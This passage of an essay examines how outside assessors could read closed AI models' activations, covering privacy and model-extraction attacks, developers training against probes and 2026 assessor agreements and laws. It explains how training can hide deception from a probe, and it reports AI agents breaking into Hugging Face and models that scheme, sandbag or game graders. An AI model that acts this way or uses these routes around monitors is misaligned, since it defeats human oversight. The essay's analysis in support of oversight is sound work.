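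None of this helps the department if the developer tested one model and serves another. The group could send the same prompts to both and compare the answers, but *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that behavioural tests can't verify that a served model is the expected version. It also describes SVIP, in which the provider returns activations with each answer so that the customer can check which model produced the answer. SVIP addresses only the case where a provider secretly substitutes a cheaper model.

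A cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the weights file, is more exact because it changes if even one number in the file changes. Tlaie and Farrell suggest checking such hashes before an evaluation. The enclave can compute one for the model under test, but the group also needs one from the servers that handle customers' requests. Unless those servers also have attestation, the group has to trust the hash the developer reports for them.

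The probe may still work when the hashes don't match. Storing the weights with fewer bits changes the hash completely, but it rarely hurt the probes in Duan's study. Even when the hashes match, the agent's behaviour also depends on its system prompt and tools, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check the configuration as well.

Once the group has a match, it can submit the probe for live use. The developer might start with a shadow deployment while the department checks whether the flagged reports were false.

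### What could leak

**User data.** Activations can reveal the text that produced them. Each activation depends only on the tokens up to that point, so a private conversation could be recovered from its activations one token at a time. Someone who could get the same model's activations for any text would try every possible token at each position until the activations matched. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes at most 100,000 tries per token. Rounding differences would complicate the search, and averaging activations over many tokens would make it much harder. Developers should still treat token-level activations as they would the text itself.

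An audit that uses invented invoices avoids the privacy problem. The accounts department could also receive activations from its own conversations without learning anything about other customers. But the same search would recover the agent's hidden reasoning, so a developer that wants to keep the reasoning secret has a strong motive to withhold activations for the reasoning tokens. The developer could still return activations for the tool call and the reply, which draw on the reasoning indirectly.

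A probe's scores reveal less than the activations themselves, but they could still show, for example, that a customer has mentioned an illness. The developer can't easily tell from a probe's weights what it detects. If an assessor needs only overall figures, the developer can use differential privacy, which adds random noise to the totals so that they reveal little about any one person.

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed that even token probabilities could reveal part of a model. A language model's last step multiplies an activation of d numbers by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The resulting lists of numbers vary in only d independent directions, so an attacker who collects enough of them can find d by counting the directions. The researchers found that d was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage, two older OpenAI models, and recovered the matrix for each. OpenAI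 and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

An activation API would reveal d immediately, since anyone can count the numbers in a vector. It could reveal far more if users could choose exactly where to read. Many steps inside a layer multiply a vector x by a matrix W to give y = Wx. Put d independent inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and their outputs in a matrix Y, and then

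W = YX⁻¹

If each activation has 8,192 numbers, an attacker would need 8,192 suitable tokens, or roughly 6,000 words of text, to recover one square weight matrix, apart from rounding errors. The developer of a closed-weight model could prevent this by returning activations only from between layers, never both the input and output of the same multiplication. It would also need to limit how many activations it returns, because a competitor could train its own model to imitate them.

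Probe submission has a similar weakness. If a probe's weights are 1 for the first number in the activation and 0 for the rest, its raw score is that first number. With 8,192 such probes, one for each number, an assessor could reconstruct the whole activation. A developer can defend against this by limiting how many probes each assessor submits and by returning rounded scores or flags.

**The probe itself.** A developer that holds the probe can add its score to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

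total loss = ordinary loss + λ × probe score

where λ sets how strongly the probe counts. Training might make the agent more honest. It might also leave the agent just as deceptive and move the evidence to a direction in the activations that the probe doesn't read. The probe's scores would fall in both cases, so they could no longer show which had happened. A developer could cause a milder form of this problem without meaning to, by training several versions of a model and releasing the one with the lowest scores.

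Brundage and colleagues say that companies should commit not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. They also suggest adding marked examples to the tests so auditors can later check whether a model was trained on them. An agreement about probes would need similar terms for the probe's weights w and every score it produces.

A developer can use a secret probe's raw scores to reconstruct it. A linear probe on this model has 8,193 unknown numbers, and each raw score gives one equation. About 8,200 scored tokens would be enough if the developer had the matching activations, which it always has for its own traffic. Seeing only flags would slow the developer down, but it could still train a good copy from enough of them.

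A probe that monitors live traffic is thus unlikely to stay secret from the developer that has to act on its alarms. The outside group could submit one probe for live monitoring and keep a second one, trained on different scenarios, secret for audits. The audits would run in an enclave that returns scores only to the group. If a new model did much better on the live probe but no better on the secret one, the group would have reason to suspect that the developer had trained against the live probe.

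## What outsiders have been given and what the law requires

Outside assessors have gained more access to closed models over the past few years, but most of that access has been to text. They have queried unreleased models, read hidden reasoning and worked at a developer's offices. Only one of the agreements OpenAI has announced is mainly about a model's internal computation. It is with Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

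### From test queries to hidden reasoning

OpenAI has used outside testers since GPT-4. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work. Some organisations test early versions of a model with their own methods. Others review OpenAI's methods, as they did when OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Subject experts try the model on realistic tasks, such as planning work in a biology laboratory, and judge how much it would help a novice.

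For GPT-5, OpenAI gave testers early checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during development. Some testers had versions with fewer safeguards, and for some, OpenAI agreed to keep none of their data. Several could read the chain of thought directly, which helped them look for scheming and deliberate underperformance. The post does not list activations among what OpenAI shared.

Excerpts from OpenAI's contracts show that an assessor needed the company's written approval before publishing. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models and anything the assessor created or discovered by using them, so a probe trained on an unreleased checkpoint would have been confidential. The definition covers individual versions and snapshots, so results from a checkpoint that OpenAI never released could stay confidential after the finished model went on sale. Another excerpt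 ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, and some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, got similar access from several developers in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

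These assessors could therefore read reasoning that paying customers can't, which is an improvement on the black-box audits that Casper and colleagues described in January 2024. But reading the reasoning doesn't help in the cases where activations matter most, when a model recognises a test or lies without writing anything about it.

### Two visits to OpenAI in the summer of 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let three researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

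The researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have significantly worse judgement than people. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More days on site and a better way to choose what to read would both have helped.

A probe might have picked out the passages most worth a researcher's time. To run one, the team would have needed either activations that OpenAI had saved during the attack or a replay of the transcripts through the same model, and Mother Jones mentions neither.

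METR and Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, and the computers they used never left the building. The researchers found several vulnerabilities, which OpenAI says it has since patched.

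This review gave outsiders an unusually close view of a developer's monitor. But examining a monitor's code is different from running your own monitor, and CNA's report doesn't mention access to activations.

### The four agreements of November 2026

In September, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the companies' commitment as "employee-like access" to training, evaluation and deployment.

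On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. It said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the Trump administration. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying it had agreed in the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that OpenAI cited the accord and not Altman's stronger promise, and worries that the company is retreating from that promise.

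Depending on the assessment, the four organisations can get checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation and conversations with staff. The table summarises the public accounts of each agreement. A dash means the point is unclear from those accounts.

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Analyse model internals to monitor and debug training | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests |
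| Duration | Four months, with six people | – | – | Six weeks from early December |
| Models | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints | Internal models | Checkpoints from the selected run | A handful, including at least one internal-only model |
| Access to activations | Not listed | Very likely, since the work is on model internals | Not listed | Not listed |
| Access to monitoring systems | Monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Uses its own platform | Misalignment monitoring records for the run | Not listed |
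| Publication | Two public reports, subject to redaction | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings | OpenAI says assessors may publish findings | A public report, subject to redaction, with no results on internal-only models |

Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of their successors, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI breaks this question into four claims for Apollo to assess: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

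According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Apollo can use relevant code and datasets as evidence, along with results from reinforcement-learning runs and the available reasoning and rewards. It can also query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI can limit all of this to particular claims, models and periods.

This should be enough to look for training tasks that reward subversion and to check whether a text monitor detects suspicious reasoning. It is less suited to testing the claim that such reasoning would be detectable, because a model might not write its reasoning down. In May, Apollo Research included activations in its own list of minimum access. OpenAI has promised Apollo the "tools and compute" for independent testing, which could include tools for reading activations, but the public descriptions don't mention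 any.

METR can choose its own priorities within the selected training run. It can sample from checkpoints, read transcripts from training and evaluation, and study the records of OpenAI's misalignment monitor. METR could compare the transcripts with the monitor's records to find bad behaviour that the monitor missed.

Those records might also show how well OpenAI's activation classifiers work, since the classifiers are the first stage of the company's internal monitoring. If OpenAI includes the classifiers' scores, METR could measure how often they missed a problem, even without receiving any activations itself. If the records contain only final alerts, METR couldn't tell whether a classifier or a later investigator made the mistake. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would examine the monitors themselves.

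Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will be able to read raw chains of thought, review a large number of past transcripts and use some of their own tools. OpenAI will pay for the computing but not for Transluce's work. The two organisations plan a more complete assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

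### Goodfire's work inside the model

Goodfire will send interpretability researchers to work at OpenAI. They will use the company's own software to analyse models during training, looking for known risks and unexpected behaviour that ordinary monitoring might miss. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a report by a Chinese technology site, describes the work as "model forensics" and says Goodfire's access includes internal signals from the training process.

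The public descriptions don't specify which signals, but it would be hard to study a model's internal computation without activations. Goodfire might, for example, save activations from a fixed set of tasks at every checkpoint. Suppose signs of the model representing its grader became steadily more common in those activations, while its written reasoning hardly changed. The researchers could look for the tasks where this began and check whether training had rewarded the model for getting high scores from the grader without doing the work.

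Unlike an audit of the finished model, monitoring activations during training lets the developer see when a problem starts, compare the checkpoints on either side and perhaps change the training before the problem gets worse. But the model changes throughout the run, so Goodfire would have to keep rechecking its probes.

The results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who plan to use them to make their models safer. Goodfire publishes what it learns as the work continues. This arrangement is sensible for fixing faults, but it gives the public less assurance than an audit would, because an auditor's job includes telling outsiders when a company has failed to fix something.

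OpenAI might train its models to score well on Goodfire's tools without making them more honest, as could happen with any probe whose scores the developer can see. The announcements don't specify whether Goodfire's measurements can affect training in this way.

Goodfire has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI was trying to understand its security incidents. According to IT之家's account of that report, a senior OpenAI manager suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, four times its valuation in February. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers.

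That decision gives Goodfire some independence, since its future doesn't depend on OpenAI alone. But OpenAI may still be an important customer or a future buyer, and Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair given who will receive the findings. The arrangement is still the clearest public example of an outside organisation studying the internals of OpenAI's closed models.

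### How far this is from an employee's access

Many safety researchers think the four agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research's staff can discuss confidential matters only with people OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with anyone else.

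Conversations matter because assessors don't always know what to ask for. An engineer might mention that an earlier probe had caught a problem, or that the monitoring didn't cover a certain kind of run. An assessor who had only the documents OpenAI selected might never find out.

Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate, and sets different terms for each. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer. But OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October. METR wrote at the time that outsiders running their own experiments should ideally be able to use the company's code and infrastructure much as an employee working on similar questions could.

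OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

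Both sides may be right about the facts. The assessors have access that most outsiders have never had, but it isn't what Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. CNA notes that companies worry about evaluators taking secrets to rivals, which helps explain the restrictions.

Even full employee-level access might not include activations, because a large company can restrict its most sensitive systems to a few teams. An agreement meant to support activation monitoring would need to mention activations and specify which models and layers it covers.

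### The dispute with Apollo Research

The disagreement over access became public in early December. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo Research, accused OpenAI of withholding access it had agreed to give. He wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole evaluation as covering only one part of one model's training. Outside experts told TechCrunch that this limit would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems follow their developers' goals.

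Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI planned to give at the start. According to Chen, the assessors have access to the company's largest training run so far, the transcripts, the monitors and staff, and Apollo can ask for more. He was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions publicly while the two sides were still negotiating.

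Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI intended to start with one run and add more later. Still, a single reinforcement-learning run can't support all four claims Apollo agreed to assess. It might show whether the training encouraged subversion, but it couldn't show whether models had attempted subversion while OpenAI's employees used them for other work.

Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard to know how serious the disagreement is. Nightingale considers the access insufficient and expects Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Such a report would still be useful to the public, provided Apollo can explain what it asked for and why the answer mattered.

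### Control over what assessors publish

Assessors have won more freedom to describe the limits of their work. Under the contract terms OpenAI published in 2025, assessors needed its written approval to publish. In the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the two groups couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

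The November agreements make it easier for readers to know when evidence is missing. Apollo Research can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

Information from conversations is harder to publish. Apollo can report what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. An employee's remark about a failed monitor could therefore guide the investigation without appearing in the report.

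Transluce faces a stricter limit, because it can't publish any results about internal-only models. If it found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but missed deception in an unreleased one, its public report could include only the result about the released models. Transluce will give the full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access or redactions.

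Redactions could make published results on activations almost impossible to check. An assessor might report that a probe detected 80% of lies, but the published version might omit the layer it used, its training examples and its errors. Readers would have to trust the assessor's judgement, much as they now trust the developer's when it publishes results from its own probes.

### Customers' traffic

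None of these arrangements, as their participants have described them, includes an outsider running an activation monitor on production traffic. OpenAI announced that the first assessments will cover only training and internal use. METR will study a monitor's records, Transluce will study tests, and Goodfire's work concerns training runs. The UK's AI Security Institute saw live labels from OpenAI's misuse classifiers while testing GPT-5.6, not while monitoring other people's requests.

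A private agreement could still exist, since companies don't publish all their contracts. Outsiders also have good reasons to begin with training data and tests, which usually involve fewer privacy problems than customers' conversations. For now, the accounts department has to rely on the provider for any activation monitoring.

### What the law requires

A legal right of access would matter most where a developer refuses to give access voluntarily. The table covers the main European and US state measures. "Not checked" marks a point that still needs to be confirmed against the measure's current text or status.

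| Measure | Does it name activations? | Who gets access | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | No | The European Commission, including experts it appoints | From 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 | Yes | Internal evaluation teams and qualified outside evaluators | Published in July 2025; voluntary for companies that sign |
| California SB 53 | No | No outside assessor; the state receives reports | From 1 January 2026 |
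| New York's RAISE Act | No | No outside assessor; the state receives reports | From 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | No | Private certifiers, under rules they would develop | Later status not checked |
| California AB 1405, in its 2025 form | No | Nobody; it would regulate auditors | Auditors would enrol from 2027; later status not checked |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

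The European Commission has the strongest of these powers. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the provider's documents aren't enough to judge whether the model complies with the law. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are risks from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API or other suitable technical means, including source code.

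Activations would plausibly fall under "other technical means", especially if the Commission could show that its evaluation required them. A provider might argue that queries and documents were enough. The Commission must give reasons when it requests access, and a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, an independent expert could read a closed model's activations, but only if the Commission appointed that expert. Researchers and customers can't request this access themselves. The article covers evaluations of models, so it would be a poor legal basis for continuously monitoring what customers send to them.

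Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Appendix 3.4 of the code requires signatories to give evaluation teams adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, that includes activations, gradients, the raw scores from which a model computes token probabilities, and chains of thought. Teams should also get the version with the fewest safeguards.

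Appendix 3.5 extends this to outside evaluators. A company must normally bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as doing its own tests, and give them adequate access, information and time. It can go without them if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. Under the code, 20 working days is enough for most evaluations. That is far longer than the week or less evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but somewhat shorter than Transluce's pilot.

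The code also bars companies from storing or analysing an outside evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission. This would help evaluators keep their test cases secret, though it would be hard to confirm that a company had complied when the tests ran on its own servers.

People can disagree about what "where appropriate" requires. An evaluator testing whether a model knows how to make a weapon might need only queries, while one testing whether a model recognizes tests without saying so would have a strong case for access to activations. The company decides first, and the AI Office would have to challenge the decision if it seemed unreasonable. Even an evaluator who received activations would use them to test the model, not to monitor the public's requests.

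California's SB 53 relies instead on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, explain how they use outside assessors and report serious incidents to the state. They must also summarise any outside evaluation when they release a new frontier model. But the law doesn't require a developer to hire assessors or give them any particular access. A company could comply by truthfully reporting that its assessors had only queried the model.

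New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish their safety practices and report incidents. These reports might reveal that a monitor had failed, which could lead regulators to ask more questions, but they wouldn't give outside researchers the data they need to find the failure themselves.

The two California bills concern who certifies and audits AI systems. As introduced, SB 813 would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI systems, with developers getting some legal protection in return. A certifier could have insisted on activation access, but the bill didn't require it to. AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state and follow rules on independence. Those rules could help with conflicts of interest like those around Goodfire, but they wouldn't give auditors access to any models.

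Courts might provide another route. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over what he describes as a loss of control, and counts the Hugging Face attack among 80 incidents. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, but not activations it never stored, so the state might have to ask for the transcripts and the exact model version, and have an expert replay the transcripts through the model.
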